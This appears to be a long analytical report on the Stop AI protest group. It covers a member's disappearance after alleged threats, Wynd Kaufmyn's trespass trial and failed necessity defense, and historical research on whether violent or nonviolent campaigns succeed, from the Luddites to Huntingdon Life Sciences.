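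It's unclear whether the hunger strike was a Stop AI protest. Reichstadter told Morgan that he had left the group amid internal disputes in August 2025, before the strike began. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed him in 2025, but it made that statement four days after the firebomb attack on Altman's home, when it had good reason to distance itself from its founders. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) lists the hunger strike among the group's own actions, and KQED was still calling him a member in December 2025. In 2026 he spoke at one of the group's press conferences, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described him as "currently affiliated." Perhaps he lost any formal role in 2025 but stayed close to the others, with whom he still shared a court case. It remains unclear whether he quit or was pushed out.

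### The subpoena served on stage

In early November 2025, Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when an investigator from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena to testify at the trial of the Stop AI defendants. Stop AI claimed credit online, and the story made national news.

Altman's lawyers got the subpoena thrown out in December, and he did not testify. Still, serving it had brought Stop AI more attention than months of blocking doors. Reichstadter credited the blockades, arguing that without them there would have been no trial and no subpoena.

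### November 2025, day by day

Most of the information below comes from Stop AI members, especially Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who says Kirchner attacked him. Hall showed a reporter an emergency room discharge form to support his account.

On Tuesday, October 28, members elected Yakko, who had joined earlier that year, as their leader. He and others wanted a less frightening message than Kirchner did. "I think that made him feel betrayed and scared," Yakko said later.

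On Sunday, November 16, Kirchner argued with the others at a planning meeting over the wording of messages for a coming demonstration. He walked out, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. Yakko says Kirchner came back that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Yakko refused because he worried about what Kirchner might buy, and he says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Yakko to the hospital, where staff checked Yakko for a concussion.

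**Monday, November 17.** Yakko says that Kirchner apologized but seemed torn, complained that the movement was too slow, and told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." No one else has publicly confirmed the remark. Members called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call.

From Tuesday to Thursday, the group dealt with the matter privately. It expelled Kirchner, but its public statement does not date the expulsion. Members were still in contact with him on Thursday evening and did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon.

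Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that day with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Stop AI had invited supporters to a press conference at the courthouse, and the invitation quoted him as saying he had a legal and moral obligation to stop OpenAI. He didn't appear, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. Members who went to his home in West Oakland found it unlocked with no one inside. His laptop and phone were there, but his bicycle was gone. They called the police again and warned the AI companies.

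Just before 11 a.m., a 911 caller reported a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay indoors and sent them three photographs of the suspect. It also told them to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Later that day, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity."

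On Saturday, November 22, Stop AI publicly named Kirchner, disavowed what he had done and asked him to let his friends know he was all right. Its statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter under *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought this was a bad way to end a warning to people who feared he might come to their workplace.

It is doubtful whether Kirchner ever threatened OpenAI directly. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several of its offices and "murder people." But Stop AI, whose members made at least some of the calls that day, said it knew of no specific threat. The accounts became more alarming as people repeated them. The group wrote that Yakko feared Kirchner might obtain a weapon. On the police radio, this became a report that he might already have bought weapons, and Transformer later wrote that he had hit someone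 who stopped him from trying to buy them. No public evidence shows that he had a weapon or tried to get one.

No attack followed. Friends searched for Kirchner every day in the first weeks, and some thought he had gone camping, since camping gear was also missing from his home. He was still missing in July 2026, and there have been no public reports since then of him being found.

### Why it may have happened

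People who knew Kirchner most often mention his fear. He repeatedly said that AI might kill his sister. He and others in the group believed that time was short, and Kaufmyn spoke publicly of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticizes groups that warn of extinction, argued on Techdirt that the affair was a case of radicalization by "AI Doomerism." In her view, constant talk of imminent death turns abstract fears into real threats against the people who build AI.

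Fear alone is a poor explanation, because Kaufmyn and Reichstadter believed much the same thing and did not turn to violence. Kaufmyn went to jail for sitting in front of a door. Something else, either alone or combined with fear, must have set Kirchner apart from them.

His impatience is easier to connect with what happened because, if Yakko remembers the conversation correctly, it is the reason he gave. Stop AI had told its members that a small group could easily stop AGI. After a year of blockades the companies had not slowed down, and two weeks after the group's biggest publicity success, Kirchner apparently still thought that nonviolence wasn't working. Someone who expected the campaign to take decades might have been less disappointed.

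The group's structure probably made the conflict worse. Its members had lived in one house, so a political quarrel could easily become personal. Kirchner had helped found Stop AI, then saw other people take control of its message and money within a few weeks. Such disputes are common in small organizations, and most do not send anyone to an emergency room. But Kirchner could not get at Stop AI's money without Yakko's consent, a safeguard that may have mattered a great deal.

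Friends also describe Kirchner as under personal strain. One member, who had become depressed during her years of protesting nuclear weapons, sometimes urged him to slow down and take a breath. Kaufmyn told Morgan, whose feature appeared in UnHerd, that she could tell Kirchner was "really depressed" and wanted to help, but he was "very guarded." Ellen called it a mental health crisis. No doctor has said so publicly, and people often reinterpret someone's behavior once they know what happened later.

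Ellen wrote afterward that he felt responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might "act out to this extent." He said that he and the organizers had sometimes pushed back against each other, but that he had not expected this. He also asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. He had never found such forecasts convincing. In a 2024 commentary, he had written that AGI within a year made no sense, but had told readers who did believe in such short timelines that it was time to act.

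These explanations overlap, and a single case can't show how much each one contributed. It also can't show that civil disobedience leads to violence. One member of a group of perhaps 20 allegedly hit a colleague and frightened the others, and nobody knows what he would have done next. As with the court records, there is no comparison group, because reporters rarely cover similar groups in which nothing happened.

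The case shows that a sincere pledge of nonviolence can fail. Stop AI had promised in its proposal never to turn violent, and Kirchner had publicly made the same promise many times. The case also shows that colleagues may notice a change long before the police do, even if they misjudge it. The group's members refused him money, expelled him, called the police twice and warned the companies, which hurt their own reputation somewhat. They could have warned the companies on Monday instead of Friday, but they were in touch with him and thought the danger was limited. Expelling a distressed person also separates him from the people best placed to watch him. A similar problem arises online. Daniel Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum after he was firmly told that talk of violence would get him banned.

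### Stop AI since Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI no longer depends on one leader. Levy described Yakko as its interim leader in November 2025, Kaufmyn later sat on a leadership council, and by April 2026 the group had five coleaders. Kaufmyn said members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring them as they try to build a healthier internal culture. Extinction Rebellion calls its own version "regenerative culture" and strongly emphasizes members looking after each other.

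Stop AI has also changed its message, and now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Yakko thinks that people who become too scared "just kind of shut down." The group's last public event of 2025 was a vigil outside City Hall, where members with lanterns prayed for every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies. Reichstadter kept to the older approach. In early December, police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly defying a court order to stay away, after he announced online that he would keep protesting there.

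Stop AI remains very small. About 20 members came to its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. About as many people turned up after her sentencing, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Opposition to data centers grew much larger over the same period, but the group gained little from it.

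Valerie Sizemore, a coleader, told Goldman after the attack on Altman's home that nonviolent organizing had become more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do." That may be true for some people, but Kirchner had such an outlet for more than a year. By the summer of 2026, Kaufmyn and others were starting to turn from company offices to San Francisco's elected supervisors, whom they hope to persuade to join their cause.

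## How a court treated the blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI had wanted a trial from the start, and Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher, was its first member to stand trial in San Francisco. The jury convicted her on all four charges in June 2026, and she went to jail in August.

### The chained door and the charges

On February 22, 2025, OpenAI called 911 after protesters chained its front door, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, and officers cited them. KQED reported that the defendants readily admitted blocking the business and said they were going to court to publicize their cause.

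Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The statute behind the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave, and no account of the day describes a riot. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days.

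Kaufmyn's co-defendants were Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. Kirchner's case stalled when he disappeared in November 2025. A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises because of an earlier arrest, and on December 4 police arrested him there again. He was still in the county jail without bond the next day. Such an order makes a protester much easier to jail, because he can break it simply by being on the premises. Reichstadter was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened and spoke at her press conference. The press has not reported an outcome in his case, on either the blockades or the alleged breach of the order.

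### The subpoena for Altman

The defense wanted Sam Altman to testify. According to Futurism, investigators from the public defender's office tried to deliver a subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal before one of them served him on stage. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash it. Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and the court quashed the subpoena in December.

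News reports don't give the court's reason, but relevance is a plausible one. Altman's views on extinction had no bearing on whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door, so his testimony would have mattered only if the defense could argue necessity, which was still undecided. Kaufmyn made the same connection when she told Gazetteer SF that calling him would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the defense. The lawyers could also quote Altman without calling him, and Kaufmyn often cited his remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us." She said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, hoped to reissue the subpoena, but there is no report that Mishaan did.

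### What a necessity defense requires

California judges created the necessity defense, and they keep it narrow. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) restated the rules on April 30, less than six weeks before prosecutors announced the verdict against Kaufmyn. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, had led hundreds of people to an egg farm to document conditions and take away suffering hens. To use the defense, a defendant must offer evidence of six things:

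1. The crime was meant to avert a serious harm.
2. The defendant had no other good option.
3. Breaking the law did not put people in worse danger than it was supposed to avert.
4. The defendant sincerely thought the crime was necessary.
5. A reasonable person could have thought so too.
6. The defendant did not play a large part in causing the emergency.

If any one of these lacks substantial evidence, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defense. *DxE Amicus Brief*, a filing in Hsiung's case, notes that if the jury does consider it, the defendant has to prove it. Prosecutors normally carry the burden of proof in a criminal trial.

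Kaufmyn had little difficulty with some of the requirements on the list. Human extinction is a serious harm, and nobody has suggested that she helped to cause the danger. Her sincerity is hard to doubt. She had already spent short periods in jail for protests about nuclear disarmament and foreign conflicts, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*.

She also had a good case that the blockade did no greater harm. The offices were closed that day and nobody reported an injury. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said after the verdict that protesters may not "endanger public safety as a means to an end," but her announcement does not identify anyone the blockade put in danger. She may have meant that a chained door could trap people in a fire.

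Imminence was a much bigger problem. The courts require an emergency, and Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The court in Hsiung's case decided that activists who had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian and trained volunteers were not responding to an emergency. Stop AI had published its plan to block doors and plead necessity, and had carried out similar blockades the previous autumn. If months of preparation defeated Hsiung's claim, it is hard to see how Stop AI's could succeed.

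A serious objection to this rule is that, with some dangers, the last chance to act comes long before anyone gets hurt, so waiting for an obvious emergency means acting too late. Reichstadter compared AI development to being pushed toward a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is." A lawyer supporting Hsiung similarly argued that ongoing cruelty is an emergency once every lawful remedy has failed. But the Court of Appeal did not accept that argument even for animals that were allegedly already sick and injured, and the harm Kaufmyn feared was far more speculative.

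The police had offered her the sidewalk, which weakened her claim that she had no legal alternative, because she could have delivered the same message there, a few feet away. Her best answer is that years of lawful protest had not slowed the companies. Hsiung had a stronger version of that argument, since he had gone to the district attorney and the sheriff and they had done nothing. But the court in his case faulted him for not using a state procedure for private complaints about animal cruelty, as John Simpson, a lawyer who writes for landowners in the animal protein business, explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*.

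Kaufmyn had no equivalent procedure, because building powerful AI is not a crime, and its legality creates another difficulty. In *People v. Garziano*, the Court of Appeal refused the necessity defense to people who broke the law at an abortion clinic, partly because abortion was then a protected right. The court also rejected the idea that people may commit crimes because they are sure they are morally right. No court has recognized a right to build superintelligence, so the cases differ, but a judge could still reason that legislators should decide which lawful businesses are too dangerous to operate.

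California's list does not separately require that the lawbreaking be effective, but a belief that an act is necessary is hardly reasonable if the act can't help. Locking an empty office could not have delayed superintelligence by any meaningful amount. The protesters' actual theory was that arrests would bring publicity, which would create public pressure and lead governments to act. That might be a sensible political strategy, but it depends on so many other people's decisions that it fits poorly with a defense designed for emergencies.

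### What the jury heard

Judge Michael Begert appears to have let the jury consider a necessity defense, though none of the press reports quotes his ruling or instructions. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified as an expert for the defense. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that Kaufmyn argued necessity but the jury rejected it. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, also said the jury rejected it.

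Russell's appearance alone would not prove that Begert allowed the necessity defense, because the ruling in Hsiung's case gave such testimony another way to reach a jury. The court held that necessity could not justify Hsiung's trespass, but said he should have been able to tell jurors that he honestly believed it did. Such a mistake about the law can show that a defendant lacked the specific intent some crimes require. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business is one of those crimes, and prosecutors charged Kaufmyn under the same section. Begert could have admitted some evidence about her beliefs on that ground alone. But the people who described the trial afterward referred to the necessity defense itself.

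Either way, Stop AI got more room to raise extinction in court than Elon Musk did that spring in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had also hired Russell as an expert, but the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not let Russell discuss extinction with the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The danger of AI was less relevant to Musk's case, which concerned OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a business.

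### What the verdict settled

Jenkins announced on June 9 that Kaufmyn had been convicted of the four offenses. Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of "first amendment issues," Mishaan told Gazetteer SF. That would leave three convictions, although news reports in August still listed all four.

If Begert did put necessity to the jury, the verdict also means Kaufmyn failed to prove at least one of its elements, but there is no way to tell which. Jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the sidewalk. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes the jury as unconvinced that the fear of AI justified breaking the law, a separate question from whether AI is dangerous.

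Stop AI had billed the trial as the first in history in which ordinary jurors would be asked about the threat of extinction, but the jurors did not have to answer that question. They also did not have to decide whether the blockade was morally right, since a person can be guilty of trespassing for a good cause. Kaufmyn took the verdict as a sign that her peers did not understand the danger and said it made her "disappointed in humans," but she was probably reading too much into it.

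### How climate protesters fared

Climate activists have tried the same defense for years with mixed results. In 2018 a Massachusetts judge accepted it from 13 people who had blocked construction of a gas pipeline in Boston. Sightline (2019), a research organization in the Pacific Northwest, describes this as the first success for climate protesters in the United States. The victory was limited, because prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions and no jury heard the case.

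Ken Ward's case in Washington state was more serious. Ward broke into a pipeline facility in 2016 to shut off the flow of oil, and the trial judge excluded all testimony about necessity. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because excluding that testimony had denied him the right to present a defense, according to Legal Newsline's *Environmental activist's conviction overturned*. The court gave Ward a chance to argue necessity before a jury, but it did not find that his break-in was justified. The case closest to Kaufmyn's is probably that of another climate activist in the state, who was allowed to argue necessity and lost. He received 60 days, most of which he could serve as community service, according to the personal blog How to Save the World.

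Kaufmyn lost her case even though the jury heard her expert. A different group of pipeline protesters was acquitted because they had not damaged the pipelines, and the jury never heard their climate experts. Such an acquittal can disappoint defendants who want a platform, and one of the protesters told Common Dreams (2018) that she was "heartbroken" about it.

These cases suggest that defendants who are allowed to argue necessity are still far from an acquittal. There are too few cases, from too many different courts, to calculate a success rate.

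### Jail as a message

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Some outlets reported seven, which is also correct because each day she spent in jail counted as two. The court also imposed fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. That order probably bars her from the stretch of sidewalk where police had told her she could legally protest. Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date.

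Kaufmyn, by then 69, reported to jail on August 14. She is the first person known to have received a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Supporters and several news outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had been in the county jail eight months earlier for allegedly breaching his stay-away order.

She had said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences and was focused on "getting the message out." Her jailing publicized that message better than the trial did. The opening of the trial drew almost no reporters, but newspapers and websites in several countries covered her jailing. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* broadcast her speaking from jail about surveillance, war and lost jobs as well as extinction. The timing helped attract reporters, because that same month Senator Bernie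 Sanders asked the big AI companies to pause and more than 1,000 researchers at frontier laboratories signed a warning about losing control of AI.

*AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) condemned Kaufmyn's sentence on behalf of a rights group and called for the protection of peaceful protest. Russell said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished." But prosecutors charged her with blocking a door and refusing to move, and the police had offered to let her express the same beliefs nearby. It is fairer to ask whether a week in jail was proportionate. By comparison, Hsiung served about half of a 90-day sentence after a much larger protest.

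### No reported appeal

There has been no report that Kaufmyn appealed, but the law she would have relied on may soon change. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reported in July that Hsiung and the state attorney general have both asked the California Supreme Court to review his case. The attorney general's office complains that under the Court of Appeal's ruling "a belief in necessity is now a defense" to crimes that require specific intent. If the ruling stands, people who blockade an AI company could try to defend themselves against some trespass charges by showing that they sincerely believed the law allowed their actions. They would need evidence of good faith, such as the written advice Hsiung had from a law professor. Reichstadter announced a "right of necessity" just before he locked OpenAI's door, but a jury might want evidence beyond his own statement.

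## What the history of other campaigns shows about violence and disruption

Protesters arguing about tactics usually appeal to history. Advocates of nonviolence cite a count of revolutions in which unarmed movements won about twice as often as armed ones, and a study that attributes Richard Nixon's election to the riots of 1968. People who find nonviolence too weak can point to machine-breakers and to the animal rights activists who nearly bankrupted a company. None of these cases involves AI. Researchers also couldn't choose which movements would turn violent, so it is hard to separate the effect of a tactic from the circumstances that led people to choose it.

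### Counting revolutions

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Almost all of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

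The two political scientists offer two main explanations: more people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to fight, and a government that attacks unarmed people risks losing its own supporters. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to win outright. Nonviolent methods were also expected to help campaigns win by leading more soldiers and police to defect, but they had no significant effect on defections.

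Most of the campaigns counted as violent in these figures come from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) repeats the sociologist Ben Case's objection that the data contain no measure of riots. A mass movement with some rioting at its edges can therefore count as nonviolent. The study compares mostly unarmed uprisings with guerrilla wars, so it can't show whether a firebomb helps or hurts a protest movement.

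Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* that undemocratic countries that had riots were more likely to liberalize. Riots may have caused some of those reforms, but people may also be more willing to riot when a regime already looks weak.

Many campaigns also mix violent and nonviolent methods. The African National Congress used both at different times, and about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in a later version of the data had a violent flank. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns and found that a simultaneous armed struggle brought no direct benefit. Campaigns alongside an armed struggle also drew fewer participants, and lower participation was associated with a lower chance of success. Here too the cause could run the other way, if activists take up arms because few people joined their protests. Experiments on the radical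 flank effect avoid that problem, though they test much milder tactics.

### Missing failures

Historians usually record failed wars but may miss nonviolent movements that collapse within a month. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked experts to suggest cases they had missed. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 missing campaigns in Latin America, including 11 nonviolent ones, of which only three had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data had gaps but said Lehoucq may have used different rules for what counts as a campaign.

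Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such gaps matter. He reran the eight main regressions from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, most of which adjust for other influences on success, such as government repression. In three, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect. The book had marked those results as highly significant because, as a footnote explained, nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together. Dworschak then added simulated nonviolent failures to the fullest model that still showed an effect, which covered 134 campaigns, and found that adding just one usually made the result statistically insignificant.

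This is less damaging than it sounds, because the original result was already borderline. That result implies that nonviolence multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 7.4, so the data can't rule out either no effect or a large advantage. The model also holds the number of participants constant, so its estimate leaves out the main way nonviolence is supposed to work, which is by attracting more people. When Dworschak dropped that adjustment, the result held up with more failed campaigns assumed missing from the data, although an unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it.

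Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to the models weaken its conclusion, but they say this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan had already run an extreme test in which they recoded half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not prove more effective. Their latest defense is an August 2026 working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong," which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*.

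On balance, the data give no reason to think that armed struggle works better than nonviolence. The evidence that nonviolence works twice as well is much weaker than activists tend to assume.

### The decline since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010, but they still succeed more often than violent ones, whose success rate has also fallen. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found that 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones had succeeded overall, close to the original figures. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

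The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports that mass movements for democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. That figure is grimmer, but the two numbers presumably cover different sets of movements.

Chenoweth mainly blames the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success on changes in the movements, though governments may also have learned to divide protesters instead of shooting them. Movements now rely on marches that people can organize quickly online, and they neglect strikes, which put more pressure on an opponent. More than half of the movements in the 2010s had a violent flank, up from about a third. Average peak participation also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010.

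That is far short of the 3.5% Stop AI hoped for. Chenoweth has since cautioned against treating 3.5% as a law of politics. Movements in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011 passed that threshold and failed, and most successful campaigns never reached it. The figure describes a handful of very large uprisings, which tend to happen when a government is already in trouble.

### Campaigns against companies

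Chenoweth has also studied protests against businesses, with the business ethics scholar Tricia Olsen. Their research brief for the University of Denver, *Can Civil Resistance Work Against Corporations?* (2016), covers 185 campaigns in Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico and Indonesia. Companies made material concessions to 21% of one-off protests and 49% of campaigns with two or more events.

Persistence probably helps, but activists may also keep going because they can see a company starting to give way. Larger companies and companies that were changing their chief executive conceded more often. Companies in industries that the state depended on heavily conceded less. Chenoweth and Olsen did not compare nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, and a mining company in Nigeria is very different from a software laboratory in San Francisco. Still, campaigns against companies are closer to the situation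 of AI protesters than wars of independence are.

### Rain and the riots of 1968

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972, where the violence consisted of riots rather than war. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, compared presidential voting across counties. He treated a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles, roughly the area local news would cover, in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the vote for the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points. Violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

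But riots do not break out at random. Tension between Black and white residents might cause both a riot and a swing to the Republicans, even if the riot itself changed nobody's vote. Wasow needed something that affected the likelihood of riots but had no other connection with how people voted, so he used the weather.

After the assassination of Martin Luther King on April 4, 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, about 95% of them within a week. Fewer people go out to protest in the rain, so some places avoided a riot for a reason that had nothing to do with local politics. Wasow used that week's rainfall to predict which counties would be near a riot, then used those predictions, rather than the riots themselves, to explain the vote in November. He estimated that the riots lowered the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties.

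Wasow also checked whether rainy counties voted differently anyway. If they did, rain before King's death, or later in April when the riots were mostly over, should also have predicted the vote, but it did not. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, using a smaller effect of about two points, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

The method has weaknesses. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties may share a few weather systems, and a regional swing could coincide with one by chance. The rainfall estimates are also three to five times as large as the 1.6 to 1.8 points Wasow got from more ordinary comparisons of the same riots, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

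Wasow's explanation is that protesters' tactics shape news coverage. Front pages mentioned civil rights more often during waves of nonviolent protest, while riots led to headlines about riots and public alarm about crime. Civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of the cameras.

Riots can be judged by outcomes other than a lost election. Wasow cites research by others that found violent protest increased welfare spending in some conditions, and that rioting in Los Angeles moved some voters to the left on education measures. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968 a week after King's death. The act banned discrimination in housing and also created new federal offenses aimed at rioters.

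### A riot in the middle of a survey

In May 2016, police evicted squatters from a former bank in Barcelona, and several nights of rioting followed. A survey was already under way that asked about 15-M, the movement that filled Spanish squares in 2011 to protest against austerity. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza's *"If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd"* (2019) compared people who answered before the riots with people who answered afterward. Support for 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower in the second group. Support hardly changed among core supporters, and the drop came from weaker supporters and people outside the movement.

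Since nobody knew the riots were coming, whether people were interviewed before or after them was close to random, although people who answer a survey late can differ from those who answer early. The study measures opinion over days in one country, and support may have recovered. Even so, its finding is probably the most relevant one for PauseAI, because the riots seem to have reduced support for the 15-M movement even though they were not a 15-M protest. A group that forbids violence can apparently still lose support when other people are violent.

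### The Luddites

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, commentators compared AI's opponents with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites opposed particular uses of machines, not technology as such. In Nottinghamshire, knitters mostly smashed the frames of employers who cut pay or used untrained workers to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, croppers, skilled workers who finished woolen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did their job.

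Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages in 1812 in response to machine-breaking by knitters, a tactic the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot." It worked for a while because the knitters wanted terms that employers could grant and stay in business.

The croppers failed to get rid of the machines. In April 1812, armed mill owners and soldiers began to beat back their attacks, and a group of croppers murdered a manufacturer, William Horsfall. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the textile districts, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 pairs in 1806 to 1,462 by 1817, according to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*. Fewer than a quarter of the croppers still had full-time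 work by then.

Machine-breaking sometimes worked. In 1830, farm laborers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers had little reason to fight for them, since labor was cheap and the machines saved little money. Even so, the courts hanged 19 people and sent almost 500 to Australia. AI companies expect enormous profits from their machines, so they are much more like the Yorkshire mill owners than those farmers.

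### Huntingdon Life Sciences

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British firm that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, probably did more damage to a single company than any other modern campaign. In 1997 a television documentary showed the firm's workers hitting beagles. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, to close the company.

SHAC put pressure on the businesses Huntingdon depended on, including its banks, shareholders, insurers and customers. Much of this was lawful protest. But people also sent threats, vandalized property and harassed employees at home, and in 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house.

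The intimidation hurt Huntingdon badly. Its bank withdrew, large investors sold their shares, and an American investment bank that had rescued it later pulled out. A lender that earned a small fee from one client had little reason to put up with threats to its staff. By 2002 Huntingdon depended on the Bank of England for banking services, and the British government soon had to provide its insurance. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing its parent company shortly before trading was due to start.

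However, Huntingdon outlasted the campaign. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to disrupt an animal research organization's contracts by unlawful means, and in 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. A federal jury convicted six American organizers that year, and they received sentences of one to six years. In 2009 a British judge sentenced seven activists to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC closed in 2014, and Huntingdon became part of a larger company, Envigo, the next year.

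Animal testing as a whole continued. British laboratories reported about 2.7 million procedures in 2000 and 4.1 million in 2013, though much of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice. Lawful methods achieved something SHAC had not when, in 2022, Envigo gave up about 4,000 beagles from a breeding site in Virginia and closed the site after government inspections and an undercover investigation by the animal rights group PETA.

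### What carries over to AI companies

Huntingdon was vulnerable because it owed money to businesses that could drop it at little cost. The leading AI developers have much richer backers with far more at stake. Google owns DeepMind, and Microsoft and Amazon have tied much of their own future to OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if private backers were scared off, a government might step in, as Britain's did for Huntingdon, which had much less strategic value. Chenoweth and Olsen's finding about industries the state depends on also suggests that AI developers would be less vulnerable.

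Like Huntingdon's business, frontier AI has few companies, so protesters can easily find them and a regulator could watch them all. But stopping one would achieve little for people who fear extinction, because its rivals could hire its researchers and take its customers. Each company can also answer any demand that it stop alone by saying that less careful competitors would take the lead. Data centers are easier to stop one at a time, because each needs land and local permission.

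Slowing the whole industry would therefore take a law, and probably an agreement between governments. This makes public opinion more important than the losses protesters can inflict on any one firm. In these cases, violence has its worst record with the public and lawmakers. The riots of 1968 seem to have moved white voters toward the party of law and order, the rioting in Barcelona put off people with weak loyalties, and the attacks on Huntingdon led to laws that protected the industry.

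Nonviolent protesters cannot count on the advantages that other movements had, either. Civil rights marchers won sympathy when television showed police beating them, but when Stop AI chained OpenAI's door, officers offered to let the protesters demonstrate on the sidewalk. The closest the authorities came to a crackdown was jailing Kaufmyn for a week.

Defections may matter more, because AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could refuse to do certain work, speak out or leave. More than 1,000 of them signed a public warning in August 2026. Protesters outside the building can appeal to these researchers, but threatening them gives them a reason to side with their employer.

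## What experiments show about disruptive protest

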